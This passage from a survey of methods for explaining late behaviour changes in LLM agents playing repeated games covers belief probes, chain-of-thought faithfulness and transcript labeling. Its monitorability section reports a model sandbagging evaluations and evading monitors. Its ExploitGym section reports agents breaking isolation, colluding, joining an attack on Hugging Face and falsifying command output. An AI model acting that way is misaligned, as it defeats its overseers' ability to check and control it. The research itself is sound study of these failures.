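Here, interrupting the agent and repeating the payoffs reduced defections by 6, and changing the payoffs reduced them by another 29. If repeating the old payoffs had reduced defections to 10, we could have concluded that the agent had probably lost track of them or stopped taking them into account, and we would have learned little more from adding the bonus.

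The researcher should also include a change that makes defection more attractive, such as switching the partner to the program that cooperates whatever the agent does. An agent may take any official message about cooperation as a hint to cooperate, and if every notice in the test favors cooperation, the researcher would mistake that response for sensitivity to payoffs.

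## What the agent's reasoning and explanations show

In the experiments described so far, researchers infer an agent's reasons from its moves, but they can also ask the agent for them. An agent that defects at round 150 will usually give a reason, such as a betrayal at round 120 or an approaching last round, but how reliable that reason is depends on who wrote it and when.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is part of the model's input when it chooses a move, so the reasoning can influence the move but doesn't have to. A justification requested afterwards can't have influenced the move. The model writes it in a new call after reading the transcript, and if the software has discarded the earlier reasoning, the model has to infer a motive from the moves and messages, much as an outsider would. A label such as "retaliation" or "forgot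 the rules" comes from a person or another model that reads the finished transcript and picks from a list of categories.

### Questions with known answers

It makes sense to check what the agent knows about the game before asking for its reasons. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them questions about the game that the researchers could score. They couldn't tell from the moves alone whether a model had understood the game, because almost any sequence of moves could be a sensible way to play. They also distrusted requested explanations, because a model that has misunderstood its instructions can invent a reason to fit.

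| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules | What is the lowest payoff that player A can get in a single round? |
| Order of events | Which action did player A play in round 5? |
| Totals | What is player B's current total payoff? |

They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that moved at random. Each time, they asked about every earlier round, so round 100 alone produced 198 questions about past moves. Accuracy was between 80 and 100 percent for most kinds of question.

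An earlier version of the prompt left out the running totals. Llama 2 had to add up the record itself and did much worse on the questions about totals, so Fontana and colleagues put the totals in the prompt. This probably made the game fairer to the model, but it also meant the model could answer those questions by copying the totals without reading the record. To find out whether an agent has followed the game, a researcher needs some questions that the prompt doesn't answer directly, such as how often the partner cooperated just after the agent had defected.

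Averages over whole games can also hide a late decline. A model that answered every question correctly for 80 rounds and half of them correctly for the last 20 would still average 90 percent. The researcher should compare answers to the same kinds of question at round 30 and round 150, because some models can't count reliably even in a short record, so late errors alone don't show a decline.

AgingBench, described earlier, uses similar questions to find out where a memory system lost a fact.

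### A justification test

Researchers learn more by asking the agent for both facts and reasons than for either alone, and by checking the reasons with an experiment. They ask each question in a separate copy of the checkpoint so that it doesn't affect the live run or the other answers.

1. Restore the checkpoint just before the move, ask factual questions about the record, and score the answers against the software's log.
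2. Let the agent move, then ask for its reason.
3. Split the reason into separate claims and check each claim about the record against the log.
4. Ask what the agent would have done if an event it cited had gone differently. Ask the same about something it didn't cite.
5. Make those changes to the history and sample 50 moves from each version.
6. In other copies, ask the agent to defend a move that it didn't make.

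Suppose the agent says that it defected in round 121 because its partner had defected in rounds 118 and 120, and that it would have cooperated if the partner had. The log shows that the partner defected in round 120 but not in round 118, so the agent is wrong about round 118. The researcher then changes the partner's move in round 120 to cooperation and corrects the scores to match. If the agent's defections in round 121 fall from 41 in 50 samples to 7, its claim that it would have cooperated was right. If they fall only to 39, the partner's defection in round 120 did not cause the agent's, even though it happened and would have been a good reason.

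The question about something the agent didn't cite checks for omissions. The agent may say that a shorter transcript with the same facts would have made no difference to its behavior. If it cooperates when given the shorter transcript, its explanation left out a real cause.

A correct forecast doesn't prove that the agent has special insight into itself, because anyone who has read about the Prisoner's Dilemma would guess that players retaliate. To check this, the researcher can give the same transcript to a different model and ask it to forecast the agent's moves. If the other model does equally well, the agent's forecast may rest on general knowledge of how players behave. The runs with a changed history are still good evidence about what the move depends on, but the agent's explanation is then only a hypothesis to test with those runs.

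The trap in step 6 has two versions. The researcher can leave the transcript intact and ask, "Why did you defect in round 90?" when the agent cooperated in round 90. An agent that checks the record will correct the question. Alternatively, the researcher can change the recorded move, so the agent can't discover the change by looking up the round. This tests whether the agent can explain a false move as smoothly as a real one. If it can, the smoothness of its other explanations is very weak evidence that they are true.

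An agent may also go along with the trap question out of politeness, even when it can recall that it cooperated in round 90. The researcher should therefore first ask in a separate copy which move the agent made. If it answers correctly there but defends the false move when asked the trap question, it still has the information. The researcher should also try the trap question at round 30, as with the factual questions. Some models may detect a false record, as Claude often did when Jack Lindsey planted words in its replies.

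### Reading the answers together

The parts of the test are more informative in combination than separately.

| Factual answers | Stated reason | Runs with a changed history | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Cites real events | Agree with the agent's forecast | The cited events influenced the move |
| Right | Cites real events | Disagree | The agent had the facts, but something else produced the move |
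| Wrong | Follows from the wrong facts | Agree | The agent lost or misread part of the record, then reasoned soundly from what it had |
| Right | Cites events that never happened | Disagree | The agent probably made up the reason when asked |
| Wrong | Vague or contradictory | Disagree | The agent has lost information and can't explain its move |

Even the best result, in the top row, doesn't show that the agent acted strategically. A model that merely copies its partner's last move could also report that move accurately and predict that it would have cooperated if its partner had. The researcher still has to change the payoffs to find out whether the agent's defection depends on its consequences.

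When an agent gives a fluent reason that cites an event that never happened, it may have acted on a false belief, or it may have invented the event to answer the question. If the event already appears in the reasoning it wrote before the move, the agent had probably lost or misread part of the record by then. If the event appears only in the later justification, and the agent's factual answers are right, it probably invented the event afterwards.

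An agent's false account of the record is stronger evidence of degradation than a coherent reason is of strategy, provided that the agent could answer the same questions early in the game. Language models are good at producing plausible reasons, so they'll produce them whether the change is strategic or degraded. Suppose that an agent gives a coherent reason in 95 percent of strategic changes and 85 percent of degraded ones. If the two kinds of change were equally likely beforehand, a coherent reason raises the probability of strategy only from 50 to 53 percent. If the agent misreports what its partner did in 5 percent of strategic changes and 40 percent of degraded ones, a misreport raises the probability of degradation from 50 to 89 percent. These rates are invented, but the asymmetry should hold for any model that produces plausible reasons more reliably than it keeps track of 150 rounds.

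The misreport shows that information is missing, but it doesn't show that this caused the defection. An agent might forget what happened in round 12 and defect for an unrelated reason. Adding the correct fact to the history, like the tally described earlier, would show whether its absence led to the defection.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the action. Researchers often test this by asking a question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning instead presents the answer as the result of careful thought, it is unfaithful.

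How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 48 percent, which is far from the rate for either kind. An agent in a game might likewise mention a betrayal that hurt it but never mention advice that improved its play. If so, its silence about a helpful influence is almost no evidence of whether that influence had an effect.

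Another study reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts that don't reason at length. The study used multiple-choice questions, and its only hints invited the model to agree with the user, so it's unclear how far the advantage extends to a long game.

Researchers can also alter the agent's reasoning. One study of Claude models cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, the missing part probably had little influence. Liu and colleagues used a cruder version of this test in their repeated games by removing the reasoning altogether. A researcher studying a late defection could cut the agent's reasoning off halfway and sample the move again. If the agent defects just as often, the strategic argument in the second half may not have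 influenced the move.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints, in response to ordinary, naturally worded prompts. In some cases the models had systematic biases and wrote arguments to justify the biased answer without ever mentioning the bias. In others they took clearly illogical shortcuts to solve problems. Models trained to think before answering did this less, but they still did it.

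A comparable bias in the Prisoner's Dilemma might be a preference for whichever action the prompt lists first. The researcher could list cooperation first in half the copies of the prompt and defection first in the other half. Suppose the agent chooses the first action in most copies, citing the benefits of trust when it cooperates and the benefits of caution when it defects. Each explanation would look fine by itself, and only comparing the two halves would reveal that the order of the list had determined the move.

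Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect its behavior from its reasoning. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in apparently unrelated text.

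The overview gives no rates. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which was significantly lower at most output lengths. According to the news site Forkast, a measure of a model's control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra.

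Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and an agent in an ordinary repeated game has no such instruction. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Better behavior may explain the whole difference, but if some flags depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning, part of the drop could come from Astra writing less there. The same problem would affect a comparison of late defections by the two models, because a motive they share might appear in Sol's reasoning but not in Astra's.

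### Labels on finished transcripts

Long runs produce more text than most researchers can read, so many studies have a language model read the transcripts and label them. One widely used set of labels is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied 150 transcripts and identified 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. These fall into three groups, which cover system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger collection of 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks.

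According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the original validation of MAST found that the labeling model matched experts with 94 percent accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If two raters agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share e by chance, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

If the 94 percent is the share of agreement, a kappa of 0.77 implies that the raters would have agreed about 74 percent of the time by chance. Chance agreement is probably this high because most kinds of failure are absent from most transcripts, so both raters usually answer "no". The kappa is still high, and because it corrects for chance, it is a better guide than the 94 percent to how well the labeling model detected failures.

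*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar scheme, HORIZON, for single agents on long tasks. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot tasks. A model then labeled the failed runs using seven categories, including false assumptions, planning errors, catastrophic forgetting and accumulated errors.

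Wang and colleagues checked the labels on 40 runs. Kappa was 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between people and the labeling model. It's odd for a model to agree with people more than people agree with one another. One possible reason is that they compared the model with the labels the annotators chose after settling their disagreements. The sample is also small. If each run had one label and chance agreement was 20 percent, the 95 percent interval around 0.61 would be about 0.43 to 0.79.

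Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer, but this could happen without the agents deteriorating. An agent typically misunderstands its instructions once, near the start, while it can forget something at any step. Even at a constant rate per step, forgetting would therefore make up a larger share of the failure labels in longer runs, much as success falls with length in Mittal's geometric law.

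One run can have several labels, which Wang and colleagues see as an advantage because they can then say, for example, that a bad plan stemmed from a forgotten constraint. But the two labels show only that both problems occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to transcript labels in general for this reason, arguing that someone who reads a finished run can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it.

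The researchers' own attempt to use labels shows how easily labels can mislead. In a collection of safety tests, they found no clear difference in attack success between the channels that delivered harmful content to agents. Responses from online services accounted for 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but those responses also delivered the content in 225 of the 266 pairs of test tasks that the researchers could label, or 84.6 percent. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The researchers abandoned another measurement because its label turned out to be a proxy for how far the run had progressed. A study of late behavior is especially prone to this problem, because anything that tends to happen late will seem to be related to the change.

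Successful runs need labels too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote the MAST study as reporting that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". *Ask Your Advisor* applies the scheme only to failed runs, so its labels can't show which problems are more common in failures than in successes. If 80 percent of an agent's late collapses are labeled "forgetting", we can't tell whether forgetting is linked to collapse until we know what share of late stretches without a collapse would get the same label.

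Models that judge transcripts have particular trouble identifying when something went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that they detect a failed run much more easily than they find the step where the failure began, and that finding the step gets harder in longer runs. Every judge also tended to flag either too many runs or too few. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judge models on long computer-task runs that seemed complete but violated some detailed instruction. The judges struggled to notice the violations, and giving them tools didn't consistently help. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several judges given the same answers and definitions could still disagree about the kind of failure. A researcher who wants to know whether something changed at round 121 should therefore first find the change point from the moves, and use the judges'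 labels only to suggest what to test there.

### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

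METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain the agents' behavior. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many were confident their task was impossible, often correctly, since an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. They had also found a way to compute the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so a stolen flag would have been no more useful than a computed one.

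METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their motives. Sol tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in task solutions or other agents' runs. At least 86 agents had both tags, so the tags alone barely indicate which motive was stronger. When Sol chose a primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or runs for about 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

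The agents' actions are more persuasive than the tags. They warned newcomers not to look at the computed flags, because they thought a flag in a transcript would disqualify its owner. They worked hard to falsify the records of their own commands. One agent had prepared a script that would send the others information about the scorer after it submitted its answer. It reasoned that the script was more likely to spoil its own result than to help it, and deleted the script minutes before submitting. Its reasoning came before the deletion and matched it.

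Another agent considered whether Hugging Face might host the programs it was supposed to attack, and sent other agents to check. They found no connection, and the first agent seemed to stop pursuing the idea. This looks like a natural version of the test in which a researcher changes a fact the agent has cited and watches its behavior. But the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have just run out of budget.

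The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags. Much of what they did was therefore a reasoned response to a false premise, like Gemini's cooperation when it overestimated how long the game would last.

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified command output. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases that METR found were small, obvious trials, though it could have missed subtler ones. Researchers who check an agent's claims against a log need one that the agent can't alter. The agents seem to have cared less about their reasoning, which they thought the scorer wouldn't read, and a search found no attempts to manipulate it.

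In the investigation, one agent had clearly lost information after its software environment reset. It came across messages that it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. If asked whether it had sent them, it could have sincerely denied it.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and says the model was often unreliable. The model overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of one figure, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The results also depended on how a label was defined. At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, while looser definitions that included some other tampering gave about 50 percent.

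METR could establish that the agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI knew how it had set up the test. But METR couldn't test the agents' motives, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved and METR had no access to it. With access, an investigator could have restored agents from just before they joined the attack and told half of them that the scorer would check only the flag. In that half, an agent that wanted to break into Hugging Face to understand the scorer should have submitted its computed flag and stopped.

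## Comparing stated beliefs with the record and the moves

Questions about past rounds show whether an agent knows what has happened, but its next move also depends on what it expects to happen. A *belief probe* measures this expectation, either by asking the agent or by reading the model's internal activations. The researcher can then examine separately how the agent forms a belief about its partner from the record of play and how it acts on that belief. Game theory also separates these steps. As Friedman (2019) points out, Nash equilibrium assumes that players' beliefs are correct and that players respond as well as possible to those beliefs, and neither assumption is realistic if taken exactly.

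### A Stag Hunt

The comparison needs a game in which the best action depends on what the agent believes its partner will do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating, and hunting a hare counts as defecting. Suppose two cooperators get 5 points each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating scores 5q on average and defecting scores 3q + (1−q), or 1 + 2q. Cooperating therefore scores higher when q is above 1/3.

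Suppose the partner has cooperated in each of the first twenty rounds and the agent defects in round 21. Under a standard rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to the record, the partner's chance of cooperating again is 21/22, or about 95 percent. The researcher asks the agent for its own estimate.

| Stated q | Move | From record to belief | From belief to move |
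|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Cooperate | Sound | Sound |
| 0.2 | Defect | Broken | Sound |
| 0.8 | Defect | Roughly sound | Broken, or the agent has another aim |
| 0.2 | Cooperate | Broken | Broken, or the agent is trying to build trust |

An agent that states a 0.2 probability that its partner will cooperate is right to defect, because by its own estimate defecting earns 1.4 points and cooperating earns 1. Its mistake is the estimate, unless a message or notice gave it reason to expect a change. An agent that states 0.8 and still defects is giving up points, because by its estimate cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 2.6. It may have failed to use its belief, or it may care about something else. An agent that wants to outscore its partner will always defect here, because a defector never finishes a round behind, and an agent that wants above all to avoid getting 0 will also always defect.

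A departure near the threshold means little because the agent expects to lose few points by it. By the agent's own estimate, defecting loses 3q − 1 points, which is 0.05 at q = 0.35 and 1.4 at q = 0.8. The researcher should therefore record how many points each departure loses as well as how often the agent departs.

Moving the threshold tests the second link more directly. Affonso used a Stag Hunt that pays 4 for joint cooperation, 3 for defecting alone and 2 for joint defection, which raises the threshold to 2/3. An agent that believes q is 0.5 should cooperate under the first payoffs and defect under Affonso's. The new payoffs might change what the agent expects its partner to do, so the researcher has to ask the agent for q again, or use a programmed partner and tell the agent how often that partner cooperates.

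### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma does not work

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far, defecting earns 1 + q points more than cooperating on average, so it is the better move whatever q is. An agent should defect whether it has a perfect estimate of its partner or none, so comparing the belief with the move cannot test the second link.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. To find out whether GPT-4 had failed to notice the partner's change, they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round. Doing so earns the most points against such a partner, but a model that ignored the information and always defected would have made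 the same moves, so the moves alone don't show whether GPT-4 used the information.

Even with these payoffs, a belief can matter in a repeated game if it is about how the partner will react. Suppose that two rounds remain and the agent will defect in the last one. Cooperating now lowers its score in this round by 1 + q points. If the partner will cooperate in the last round with probability a after a cooperation and b after a defection, cooperating now also adds 4(a − b) points to the agent's expected score in that round. When q is 0.8, cooperating raises the agent's total expected score only if a exceeds b by more than 0.45. A researcher who asks only for q would miss a and b, which are needed to work out whether cooperating is the better move. With more rounds left, the agent needs beliefs about longer sequences of reactions, and the questions soon become too many and too hard to answer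 reliably.

### A partner that takes turns

Akata and colleagues got a clearer result from the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other does the reverse. People often take turns getting the 10 points. The researchers programmed a partner to alternate between the two options for ten rounds.

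GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so it coordinated with its alternating partner in half the rounds. This earned it 50 points, while following the partner would have earned 85. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onward, or from round 3 when it viewed the game as an outside observer. So in the later rounds it could predict the partner's moves correctly but did not act on this.

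GPT-4's stubbornness could have been a strategy, since a player who always insists on its favorite option may eventually force the partner to give way, which would be worth 10 points a round. But this partner never gave way, and Akata and colleagues tried different payoffs, labels and cover stories without getting GPT-4 to alternate.

Another result makes stubbornness even less likely. When GPT-4 was prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5, and coordination rose from 50 to 80 percent. The payoffs and the partner had not changed, so a player holding out for a better deal would have had the same reason to continue. GPT-4 seems to have used its prediction only after writing it out.

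Asking an agent what it believes can therefore change the behavior that the researcher wants to explain. In a long game, one question about the partner at round 100 might prevent or cause a collapse at round 121. The researcher should therefore ask belief questions in separate copies of the run, as with factual questions.

Even when the question is put to a copy, it may create the belief that the answer reports. GPT-4 might have worked out the partner's next move only when asked, not while it was choosing its own. It would then have failed because it didn't form the belief in time, but its answer would look the same as if it had held the belief and not acted on it.

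### Checking that the answer is stable

A model asked for a probability will produce a number even if it has no settled expectation. The researcher can check the number in four ways before comparing it with the moves.

The simplest check is to reword the question. "What is the chance that your partner cooperates next round?" and "In 100 rounds like this one, how many times would your partner cooperate?" should get about the same answer. Changing the order of the options or the names of the actions shouldn't affect the answer either.

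A stricter test is to reverse the question, asking one copy for the chance of cooperation and another for the chance of defection. If the answers are 80 percent and 60 percent, they total 140 percent, so at least one is wrong. The researcher may still be able to use them, because together they put q between 0.4 and 0.8. That whole range is above 1/3, so defecting in the Stag Hunt still conflicts with the belief. Answers of 50 percent for cooperation and 90 percent for defection would put q between 0.1 and 0.5, which includes 1/3 and so leaves the best move undecided.

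When a question has more than two possible answers, the researcher can ask for the probability of each in a separate copy and check whether they sum to one. Asking for all the probabilities in a single question makes this check much weaker, because the model can see the numbers it has already written. Some studies instead read the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter and rescale these to sum to one. The rescaled probabilities will do so whether or not the model's beliefs are coherent.

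Asking the agent for its belief each round tests whether that belief moves with the evidence. Suppose the agent knows that its partner is either a friendly program that cooperates 90 percent of the time or a hostile one that cooperates 30 percent of the time. Each cooperation should raise the log-odds that the partner is friendly by ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10, and each defection should lower them by ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95. An agent that starts at 50 percent should go to 75 percent after one cooperation, then drop to 30 percent if a defection follows. An answer that falls after the partner cooperates, or jumps without new evidence, suggests that the agent's stated belief isn't following the evidence.

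An agent that always says 50 percent would pass the rewording and reversal checks because its answers are consistent, even though they have nothing to do with the partner. The researcher therefore also compares the answers with the record.

### How often people follow their own beliefs

For decades, economists have asked players in games to state their beliefs, and the players' moves often don't fit their answers. In the main experiment of *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 students played a game with two actions, Red and Green, 60 times against the same opponent. Before each move, they wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each action.

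The students earned up to ten cents for each forecast. If a student gave probability r to the action that the opponent then chose, the payment was 10 − 10(1−r)² cents. A student who believes that Red has probability p, but states r, can expect to lose an amount proportional to

p(1−r)² + (1−p)r²

which is smallest when r equals p. Honesty therefore pays best on average. A language model can read about such a rule but doesn't receive the money, so the rule gives it a reason to be accurate only if it has adopted the goal of scoring well.

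Of the 1,680 moves, 1,272, or about three quarters, were best responses to the belief the student had just stated. Choosing at random would have produced half. If students followed their beliefs in a share s of rounds and chose at random in the rest, then s + (1−s)/2 = 0.757, so s is only about 51 percent. Some of the departures lowered the student's expected payoff very little, because in this game the two actions have nearly equal expected payoffs when the belief is close to 40 percent.

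The students' stated beliefs didn't follow the record closely either. On average, the stated probabilities differed by about 25 points from the opponent's actual frequencies up to that round, and this difference didn't shrink over the 60 rounds. A forecast based on those frequencies would have earned slightly more than the students' own, $4.43 against $4.26. Nyarko and Schotter also consider whether students chose a move first and then stated a belief to justify it. They can rule out that students secretly followed the opponent's average, because many moves fitted the stated belief and not the average, but they can't rule out that students used some other rule and justified the move afterward.

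People's moves match their stated beliefs less often in harder games that they play only once. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) used 14 games with three actions for each player and found that the moves and the stated beliefs were "largely inconsistent". On average, subjects failed to best respond to their own beliefs in almost half of the games. Random choice would fail two thirds of the time, so by the same calculation as before, beliefs need to explain only a little more than a quarter of the moves. In the paper's 2004 version, a statistical test that allowed for random error also rejected consistency.

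The likely reason, which matters for agents too, is that asking for beliefs led subjects to think about the game differently, much as it did with GPT-4. According to a working version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, they seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they played. Asking had less effect on what people did next. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects on later moves. Nyarko and Schotter ran a second experiment without asking for beliefs and concluded that asking hadn't focused subjects' attention on their beliefs.

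These people made moves that contradicted their stated beliefs even though none of them had a 150-round transcript to process. Such moves are therefore ordinary, and a researcher who finds one at round 150 needs to know how common they were at round 30. The table gives hypothetical results for an agent in the Stag Hunt whose partner has cooperated in about 90 percent of rounds throughout.

| | Round 30 | Round 150, if the belief has gone wrong | Round 150, if the agent no longer uses it |
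|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that the partner cooperates | 88 | 25 | 86 |
| Moves that fit the stated belief | 84 | 82 | 45 |
| Moves that are cooperative | 84 | 18 | 45 |

In the middle column, the agent's moves follow its stated beliefs as closely as before, so the researcher should look for something it misread. In the last column, its beliefs about its partner are still accurate, but they affect its moves much less. If the partner really had begun to defect, the agent would be right to state a lower chance of cooperation, and cooperation could collapse even though the agent's beliefs still matched the record and its moves still followed its beliefs.

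### Reading beliefs from activations

Asking isn't the only way to measure a belief. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read a fact from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. If h is the list, w the weights and b a constant, then

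p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To train the probe, a researcher runs thousands of games in which the partner's strategy is known, saves the activations just before the model chooses, and adjusts w and b until p matches the known strategy as closely as possible. This doesn't change the model. The researcher then scores the probe on games that weren't used in training.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two actions, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide it. The researchers trained probes to read hidden facts, such as how often the opponent chose each action or which card it held, and asked the models to state the same facts in words.

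The probes were more accurate than the stated answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder readout. A model can therefore contain information that it fails to report, so a wrong answer about the partner doesn't prove that the information is gone.

Probes can also make a model appear to have inferred more than it did. If the model's activations contain the record of moves, a probe might count the moves itself. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of probe directly on the information in the prompt. It stayed near chance for facts that require inference, such as the game's equilibrium, so the models must have inferred those facts themselves. But for how often the opponent chose each action, it came close to the probe trained on activations. That frequency is the belief that matters most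 in a Stag Hunt, so reading it accurately from the activations is weaker evidence that the model has worked anything out.

In round 15, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. A betrayal halfway through a game may therefore be represented more weakly in the activations than one near the beginning or end.

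Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the model's beliefs moved correctly from round to round. They correlated the change in belief after each new move with the change required by the log-odds rule described above. For the internal beliefs, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games and by the third turn in the other two. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but too small later. The games had no more than about 30 rounds, so the decline began while the context was still short.

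A model that represents the partner's average move would make smaller updates over time even if it weren't losing track, because one new move shifts an average over 4 rounds much more than an average over 20. The average still indicates which type of partner is more likely, but not how much evidence there is. Comparing the accuracy of early and late beliefs would help distinguish averaging from a real loss of information.

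In a long run, if a probe trained on activations from round 30 fails at round 150, the belief may have disappeared, or the model may represent it differently in the longer context. To distinguish these, a researcher can train a second probe on activations from round 150 of other games. If the second probe works, the information is still there.

### When a model has information but does not use it

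A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but that information may have no effect on the model's choice. For example, a probe might detect whether the prompt was in English or French, even though the model would defect in either language.

Sobotka and colleagues estimated how much the models lost by not acting on the beliefs a probe had decoded from them. For each two-action game, they worked out the best response to the decoded belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response did better in about 95 percent of games. That figure counts even tiny gains, such as the gain from picking the right action every time instead of 99 percent of the time, so the size of the gap is more informative. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4 percent of the possible improvement over random choice. Best responses to the decoded belief would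 have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap.

Part of the loss came from the names of the actions. The models often chose the best response with a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labeled B. They preferred A even when the researchers changed the order of the options. In a Stag Hunt where B means cooperate, a model with this preference could state a high q and still defect from the first round onward, which is another reason to measure the baseline.

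To find out whether a belief affects the choice, the researcher has to change that belief inside the model. Sobotka and colleagues did this by *steering*. While the model was choosing, they added a multiple of the probe's weights, which point in the direction that represents a particular belief, to its activations. They then compared its action probabilities with those it produced when the belief was true. In the two-action games, steering moved the probabilities closer to that target in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, steering did no better than chance.

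The belief therefore has some influence in the two-action games, but a weak result is hard to interpret. The choice may depend on a richer representation that spans many directions, only one of which the probe has found. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the model would still be failing to use available information, because every later part of the network starts by applying its own linear formula to the same activations and could read the belief as the probe does. That seems a fair account of wasted information, but it doesn't show that the model forms the belief the probe reads and then fails to act on it.

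A good move doesn't require a readable belief either. In one comparison, the larger models chose the best response most often in the condition where the opponent's type was hardest to read. They may have chosen their moves directly from the record and the payoffs, without classifying the opponent.

Putting the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs, so not every model benefits the way GPT-4 did from writing down its prediction. Stronger models may have less trouble acting on their beliefs. With GPT-5.4 mini, for which the researchers could measure only stated beliefs, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

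### A belief that settles too early

Models that reason before acting can change their beliefs within a single turn. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. The model played 250 Prisoner's Dilemma games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five programs. The prompt showed the previous ten rounds and listed the chance of another round as 70 percent, but didn't describe the opponent.

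The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of opponent it faced and one about its move. They read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows the results, in percent, before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | After | Probability of the best move, before | After |
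|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 88 | 27 | 83 |
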